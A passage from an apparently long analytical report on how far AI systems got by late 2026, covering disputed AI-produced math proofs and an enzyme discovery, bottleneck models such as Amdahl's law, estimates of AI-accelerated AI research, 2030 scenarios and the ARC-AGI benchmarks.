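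Most of the release rests on weaker evidence, since only 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about those without Lean versions.

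A proof can also pass Lean's check and still prove the wrong thing. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, shows why this check matters. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

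Human understanding is further behind. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. They include a proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

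OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, including a claimed proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it. The claim should not count as evidence until others can read the proof.

Despite these doubts, the Lean-checked results refute the view that AI can only repeat solutions people have already found. It is harder to judge how original the ideas are. The zeta manuscript's stated contribution is making two existing methods work together. But the mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving so much without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. Another manuscript addresses whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It takes a different route from the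 one on which mathematicians had been stuck, but it relies on two other new results that nobody has confirmed.

Lean also can't show whether an idea is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had only found solutions that were already published. When OpenAI published ten results from Astra in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

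### The disputed enzyme

Biologists can't check a discovery with a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses. Company scientists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes. Once the list was down to the 20 most promising, one agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

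The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. But the researchers don't know what the new sequences do, and outside experts described the finding as early and incremental. Researchers will need laboratory experiments to find out whether it is useful.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it for coding and writing. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on that information. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

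If Anthropic is right that no information leaked, Mestre's earlier work makes the discovery less new but no less impressive as a test of ability. Kirgis and colleagues chose unpublished research so that an agent couldn't look up the findings, and Claude would likewise have reached a specialist group's result without seeing it. If information did leak, Claude may have done little more than recognise what it had already been told. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the published evidence which of these happened.

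### Deciding what is worth knowing

A computer can prove endless sums such as 3,458 + 1,209 = 4,667. Each is true, and most have probably never appeared in print, but producing them wouldn't make the program a mathematician. Lean, a proof checker, would accept these sums just as it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Choosing a question worth the effort takes a different kind of judgement, and the evidence on whether AI has it is weak.

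In the Erdős test, Bloom chose the problems. In the enzyme search, scientists chose the subject, although the agents decided which of thousands of candidates looked interesting. The 722 manuscripts may contain better evidence of whether AI can choose its own research questions. Some of their questions are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did choose those questions, its good and bad choices would be better evidence of its research judgement than more proofs would be.

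This judgement also fits Patel's two conditions badly. A result's importance becomes clear when other people use it, often years later, and no developer can rerun a decade of mathematics to see which question would have led further. AI reviewers might give faster feedback. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, they rejected the agents' weak papers, which suggests that models are better at recognising poor research than at avoiding producing it, and developers could use that difference in training. But the reviewers never saw a good paper from the agents, so they may reject nearly everything.

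### What would settle the question

AISI suggests watching for AI-written papers in top journals, more AI-generated hypotheses that hold up, and prizes in contests such as essay competitions. All three are reasonable signs, but developers could produce each one without much original insight.

An accepted paper is hard to interpret without knowing how many other submissions failed. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success to announce. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A leading conference on language processing accepted a largely AI-produced paper in 2025, but AISI's experts still thought original insight was missing.

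A system can propose obvious hypotheses to raise the share that turn out to be true. In a better test, experts would estimate each hypothesis's chance of being true before anyone checks it. If they gave 50 hypotheses a 10% chance each, about five should be true, so 20 would be strong evidence that the system had found something the experts missed. An essay prize is harder to win with obvious ideas, but the judges would have to judge entries without knowing who wrote them, and the developer would have to disclose how many it had submitted.

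The more demanding evidence would cover the whole inquiry, with agents choosing their own questions in several fields, including some where experiments are slow and expensive. Their developers would publish every attempt. Specialists would have to rate the AI projects as highly as those of good human teams, without knowing which were which, and other researchers would have to build on the results. In mathematics, OpenAI could begin by publishing the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, as Sutherland has asked, along with a record of who chose each one.

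## How much would one remaining limit slow AI progress?

If AI systems became excellent at everything except choosing worthwhile research questions, people would still have to choose the questions. How much this slowed research would depend on how much of the work requires choosing questions.

Imagine that AI does 80% of a research process ten times faster than people did, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $k$, the whole process speeds up by

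$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

Even if AI did its part instantly, 20 days of human work would remain, so this project can never run more than 5 times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

Once AI is fast, giving it new kinds of work helps more than making it faster still. Making it another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8, but giving it half of the remaining human work at its present speed would raise the speed-up to 5.3.

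Anthropic reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody reorganises the work. But if experiments needed very few resources, researchers might run a hundred of them instead of thinking hard about which one to run. That would reduce the share of the work that needs good judgement.

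### Weak links and O-rings

Economists describe this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. If AI's 80% of the work improves by a factor of $k$ and the human 20% stays the same, a standard formula for total output is

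$$Y=\left(0.2+0.8\,k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. (The averages that Fourati used to combine ability scores belong to the same family.) The formula gives these improvements in output:

| Elasticity of substitution | AI's part improves 10 times | AI's part improves 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 times | 5 times |
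| 1 | 6.3 times | 251 times |
| 2 | 7.5 times | 650 times |

Output has a ceiling, however good the AI becomes, if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher. Economists call the human part a weak link when the elasticity is below 1. The rows for 0.5 and 2 differ by a factor of about two after a tenfold improvement, but by a factor of 130 after a thousandfold one, so modest speed-ups today are poor evidence of whether a ceiling exists.

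*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the training of AI models. In one example, training needs two processes that at first use the same amount of computing, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a tenth as much computing, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, making training 1.8 times more efficient. Further progress on the same process can never make training more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. The result is a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network.

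The economist Michael Kremer proposed a stricter model in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, the quality of each step multiplies the value of all the others:

$$Y\propto q_1\times q_2\times\dots\times q_n$$

If a task has ten steps whose qualities multiply, with nine done at 90% quality and one at 50%, output is 19% of the maximum. Raising the nine better steps to 99% lifts output to 46%, but it can't exceed 50% unless the weak step improves.

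The same multiplication makes the last weakness more valuable to fix. Perfecting the bad step would have added 19 percentage points before the other nine improved, and would add 46 afterwards. If AI's abilities combine in this way, progress elsewhere will draw more money and researchers to whichever ability still lags, though their efforts may not succeed.

Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two poor pilots are no substitute for a good one. This assumption sometimes fails for AI because copies of a model are cheap. MAKER, for example, made up for a fairly weak model's mistakes by having copies vote on each move.

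### What can replace a missing ability?

Voting is one of several ways in which a strength, or simply more spending, can make up for a weakness:

| Missing ability | Substitute | When it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | A long context window holding the whole record | The lesson is in the record and the agent applies it | Rereading at every step, about $170 to $660 a day in the claims office |
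| Foresight | Search through possible futures | The agent can predict roughly what each action leads to | With 10 options per step, 1,000 futures for three steps and a million for six |
| Reliability | Many attempts | Some attempts succeed, and something can pick them out | For a 99% chance of at least one success, 7 attempts if each succeeds half the time, or 90 if each succeeds 5% of the time |
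| Judgement | A person | The person knows the work and has time to look | Her hours, which don't get cheaper as chips improve |

Many attempts help only if something can recognise a good result. Ninety business strategies would just leave the manager with ninety documents to read.

A substitute also fails if it depends on the ability it is supposed to replace. Notes can substitute for learning only if the agent remembers to check them, and it didn't when the roofing firm's invoice arrived.

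Many of the remaining cases depend on price. A company may pay for 90 attempts at a valuable proof but not at a routine insurance claim. Substitutes that use extra computing become more affordable as computing gets cheaper, so a limit that is too expensive to work around this year may hardly matter in three years. Human judgement has no similar downward trend in price, so if computing keeps getting cheaper, the work that still needs people will probably make up a growing share of the cost.

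### Adoption, revenue and investment

A limit can slow AI progress by making the systems less useful to customers, who then pay less towards the next generation. The claims office shows how a weakness in learning could do this.

Suppose an experienced employee needs 60 minutes to settle a claim. With an agent drafting the decision, she spends 10 minutes explaining things it didn't retain from earlier claims and 10 minutes checking the draft. One time in five she has to redo the claim herself, which adds 12 minutes on average. The total is 32 minutes, so she works 1.9 times as fast. An agent that had learned the job and needed no explanations would cut the total to 22 minutes and make her 2.7 times as fast. If checking took 40 minutes instead of 10, today's agent would save no time.

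The explanations also never end. At ten claims a day, they take about 208 hours over six months, whereas a new colleague would need fewer each week.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the financial side of AI progress as a feedback loop: better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more chips and data, and these produce better AI. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so if agents' inability to learn a job halves the extra revenue from each improvement, it also halves the strength of the whole loop.

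AI companies have grown so far despite modest benefits for their customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

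Outside investors also fund much of these companies' spending, so investment depends on their expectations as well as on current sales. They may keep funding companies for years despite a known weakness if they believe someone will fix it, but could cut back suddenly if they lose that belief, even while revenue is rising.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A limit can also slow progress inside AI companies by leaving work that their researchers can't hand over to AI. Nearly all the figures on this come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing to be ahead.

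OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the company's research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay.

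The same data show that the agents still depended on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Amdahl's law predicts this shift, and in the 28-day project people's share of the time has already risen from 20% to 71%.

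Anthropic published its own index that month. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, a report for Business Standard, that the index uses a scale from AL0 (work done without AI) to AL5 (work AI does with no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put none of the areas it measured at AL5.

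Claude itself produced these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy assigned the levels. Even if the ratings are accurate, a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If all tasks took equally long, and the 26% had taken no time while nothing else changed, work would have gone only 1.35 times faster.

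Staff surveys give higher numbers but are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the company's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic reported in September that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace. METR later made its own estimate, with access to internal data and interviews with researchers. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, although that share is very uncertain. Globaia,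 a website that tracks AI progress, explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. METR used Anthropic's own index of test results, which favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR therefore gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times overall. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

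If METR is roughly right, AI research can speed up a good deal while important limits remain. METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, and Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. AI wouldn't have to do much more than that to double the pace of research. If it makes part of the work ten times faster, that part has to be only 56% of the total.

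### When would progress feed itself?

A faster pace could level off, or each improvement could bring on a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues call the latter a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. Their test multiplies three quantities:

$$r\times x\times c>1$$

- $r$ is the return to research. Algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so $r$ is about 1.
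- $x$ is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- $c$ is the effect of more efficient algorithms on that index. They estimate it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

If one extra point makes research 10% more productive, it eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.65 of a point. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so the process dies out. It sustains itself only if $x$ is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

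Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. They took Anthropic staff's estimate that AI made them four times as productive and spread that gain evenly over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and coding is only part of research, so the true figure is probably lower. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

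The loop still matters below the threshold. At 9% per point, an outside gain of one point would eventually grow to about 2.3 points through a series of ever smaller improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also think $x$ has been rising, but most of their inputs are rough and they have almost no direct evidence on $x$. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading.

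A remaining cognitive limit would push $x$ down as AI improved. At the start of the 100-day project, making AI 1% faster would save 0.8% of the total time. Once AI's part had shrunk to 8 days out of 28, the same improvement would save only 0.3%. The loop would therefore weaken unless AI took over some of the human work.

Models are already getting better at some of that work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result doesn't involve deciding what to study, though.

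Better judgement might not be enough to keep research accelerating, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If extra thinking can't replace experiments, a shortage of chips would hold back even a company whose AI had no cognitive limits. Attempts to measure how far thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

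Research could also speed up without making AI better at ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from broad abilities that are useful in the wider economy. Agents might become very good at problems whose solutions a computer can check, yet make little progress on learning a job. But their narrow abilities might also help them discover a way for models to learn efficiently after deployment, which would remove a limit on broad abilities.

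### Scenarios for 2030

The OECD's scenarios describe how much human help AI might still need at the end of the decade. Hobbs and colleagues consider four broad paths plausible and give no probabilities:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Detailed prompts, background and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
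| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on computers that take people a month | General directions and boundaries |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, and revises its own broad goals | Collaboration where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and their lower scenarios already look dated. By OpenAI's own account, its research intern does well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, which closely resembles the "progress slows" scenario for 2030. That account covers only one kind of work, but if progress stalled now, AI would still be well above the level the OECD imagined for a stall.

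Hobbs and colleagues expect weaknesses in continual learning and in handling complex real-world situations to persist even where progress continues. They evidently don't think AI must learn like an employee before it can do a month's work. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of this scenario, memory lags while other abilities advance. Such an agent might replace a consultant hired for one project before it replaced a colleague whose value comes from ten years in the same office. The effect of the memory gap would depend largely on how well notes and long contexts made up for it.

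The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, which follow three paths for AI's abilities. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of them. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office expects AI's abilities to keep increasing, and none of the three paths is a complete stall. It also notes that even if progress slowed a great deal, companies could get more out of AI by finding new ways to build it into products.

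The UK scenarios focus more on how AI is used and how it affects the economy. Two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, assume the same slow growth in AI's abilities. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI widely and the economy hardly benefits. In Open Frontier, significant adoption leads to modest economic growth, and many more people lose their jobs.

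## Have past limits given way to scaling, and will the remaining ones?

Every scenario for 2030 depends on a guess about which of AI's weaknesses will last, and how earlier weaknesses were overcome offers some guidance. The clearest record is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have made three versions, each testing something people could do and the AI systems of the time mostly couldn't.

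People often say that scaling overcomes such weaknesses, but they use "scaling" in two senses. The narrow sense is training larger models on more data with the same method. The broad sense also includes doing more reinforcement learning and using more compute when running the model.

### ARC-AGI-1: one new rule

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids and one grid without a partner. For example, the first grid in every pair might have blocks floating at different heights, while the second has the same blocks resting at the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule (the blocks fall) and draw the missing grid, then work out a different rule for the next task.

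Chollet wanted to isolate the ability to learn a new skill from very little data. The tasks therefore use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People average about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version.

The winner of a 2020 ARC contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems got little further until 2024. During that year's contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, helped by test-time training on each task's examples (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing.

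Scaling in the narrow sense did not get language models past ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on the test if they had to answer without reasoning first. Models began to pass it after developers found a way to train them to reason at length, and this method could then make use of much more computing power.

### ARC-AGI-2: several rules at once

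The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. For example, a key in one corner might show that shapes with one hole turn red and shapes with two holes turn blue, after which only the red ones fall. People take about five minutes per task, ten times as long as on the first version.

At the launch, eWeek listed scores of 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0% for Claude 3.7. The best entry in the 2025 contest, a 4-billion-weight model from an NVIDIA team, scored 24%. In December, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task.

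It is harder to say how well people do on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gives an average of 60%, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it's unclear which tasks this figure covers. The post argues that AI has overtaken people in both ability and cost. That is plausible if the comparison is with the average person, but ARC Prize also made sure that each task could be solved by some of its 400 or so untrained participants.

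### ARC-AGI-3: a game without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by experiment which shape it controls, which shapes are dangerous and where the exit is. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

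The foundation wanted to test whether a system can explore, build a model of how something works, choose its own goals and plan. It scores how efficiently a player does this. If a typical person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, then

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so the first of five contributes only a fifteenth of the score for a game.

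Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark was released, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported its score as 0.25% in March, before the ARC Prize Foundation changed its human standard from the second-best player to the median one. An agent could score 0.50% by finishing only the first of five levels in every game and taking nearly four times as many actions as a person.

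The foundation also says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) were successful. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder. The human standard for each level is also based only on people who finished that level, so an ordinary person would score well below 100%.

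### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to decide what to write down, and only those notes carried over to later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. Astra's weights were the same in both.

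| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra did far better with no extra reasoning and a good record of the game than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. So most of its failures in the Standard harness probably came from losing information between turns.

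Still, better models explain most of the progress since March. Claude Opus 4.6 took the test through a similarly minimal interface that also carried its replies forward, and scored 0.50%, while Astra later scored 62.7%. The adapter accounts for the remaining 37 points. A good harness isn't enough for a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but Sol had started from what OpenAI itself called low scores.

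Before this dispute, the foundation had argued against harnesses altogether, on the grounds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for a particular task. It had good evidence, since a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which gives no advice about the games and worked on private ones.

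A better argument for the Standard harness is that the foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the new test would require, so a harness that does the remembering removes part of the test. But people taking the test remember their last few moves without having to write them down. The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether an AI system can master an unfamiliar game, while the 62.7% score measures how well the model chooses what to remember without help. ARC Prize now publishes both, though OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one, as EconoTimes reported in October.

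ARC Prize claims that Astra has passed the human standard for efficiency. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while a person cost about $13 per attempt.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which real work often lacks.

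### When does a fallen benchmark mean a fallen limit?

A score can also rise because developers trained for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do this without seeing the private tasks. A model generates millions of similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After enough of this training, a new puzzle is likely to resemble those the model has already practiced on.

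The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, though the prompt had given only numbers. ARC material must have been in the model's training data, but this doesn't show how much that material raised the score, since anyone can find the public tasks on the web.

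A high score may also come from a system with no general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data. After about four hours of training and testing on one chip, it had solved roughly 76% of the public evaluation tasks, about the same share as o3 had solved of the private ones. It scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

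Each new version of ARC-AGI restored the gap between people and machines, partly because its designers look for tasks that current models fail. A score near zero at launch reveals a weakness but doesn't show that it will last. The best score took five years to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1, about nine months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Models have become more general in that time, but companies have also focused more on these tests.

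ARC-AGI-3 is better protected than its predecessors because the private games deliberately differ from the public ones. A company could still train a model on thousands of its own games of the same type, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet expected any rapid rise in scores to mean real progress towards AGI. That is a reasonable reading of Astra's result if OpenAI didn't train for the test.

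Researchers also disagree about which ability the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. The foundation argues that models could already perceive the games well enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game once it had the right harness. A result from one game is weak evidence, though. If perception matters a lot, part of the rise since March may come from models getting better at reading large grids of numbers.

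Improvement on quite different tasks that need the same ability is stronger evidence that models have overcome a limit. By that standard, they have largely overcome their inability to learn an unfamiliar game within one session. Besides succeeding on ARC-AGI-3, the best models now beat the median person at Epoch AI's card game, which is also unfamiliar to them. But they improve little at the card game after their first ten or so playthroughs, so the success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't extend to learning that keeps building up over time.

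Higher test scores don't guarantee a more useful model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's impression.

### The case that scaling and ordinary engineering are enough

Among the optimists, Khoja makes the most specific forecast. In October 2025, he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on his and Hendrycks' AGI scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Khoja and Hiscott divide advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models, and changes on the scale of the transformer. They think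 ordinary work will close every gap except continual learning, which would need a standard breakthrough.

The argument that the remaining limits will also give way rests on trends. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people average 88.9%. But trends are a poor guide to when models will be able to store new memories, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on that ability. Khoja's estimate for it depends on his judgement of how soon someone will make the breakthrough.

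Amodei thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems. In August 2025, he said that developers could train models specifically to learn from their context, and perhaps update a model's weights while it works through that context. He described these ideas as close to existing ones.

Others think updating the weights may be unnecessary. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their case fairly, although Patel disagrees with it. They argue that models need about a million times as much data as people during training, but companies train a model once and spread the expense over billions of conversations. Customers instead notice how quickly a model learns within one session, and that keeps improving. If employees take six months to become useful, a long enough context window could hold six months of experience.

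Notes could let the context window cover a longer period. Suppose the claims agent reduces each working day to 500 tokens of lasting lessons. A year of 250 working days would take 125,000 tokens, about an eighth of a million-token window. When the company switched to a newer model, that model could use the same notes and edit them. The researcher Nathan Lambert takes a similar view of continual learning. Transformer reports that he told readers it was "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a fascinating problem that nobody needs to solve.

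Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is the best new evidence for this view. It worked out unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than people did, while its weights stayed fixed. But a typical human attempt at one of those games lasted about seven minutes. Six months of office work would also test whether an agent writes down the right lessons, keeps them up to date and remembers to use them, which the claims agent failed to do with the roofing firm.

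### The case that learning on the job needs a new method

Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" which nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later that it was a major obstacle.

Patel's best argument is that the useful information for politics or running a business comes from real experience, and a system has to learn a lot from a little of it because nobody can practise either thousands of times in a simulator. A model in use processes a great deal of such experience, but its weights don't change in response. Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users and does nothing to improve the model.

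He doubts that a growing context window can replace this. The stored keys and values grow with every new user and every day of work, while people compress experience as they learn, and he thinks this compression helps them see general patterns. He also suspects that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare models for long ones. He relies on a remark by Amodei that models may do worse when used with longer contexts than they were trained on, and admits that he may be reading too much into it.

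Training each new version of a model on records of how people used the last one would recover some of the lessons Patel says companies waste, although customers may refuse to share their records. The compression argument is harder to answer. Nobody has yet compared an agent that spends months in a job with good notes to one, based on the same model, that has the lessons trained into its weights.

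### The case that the whole approach is wrong

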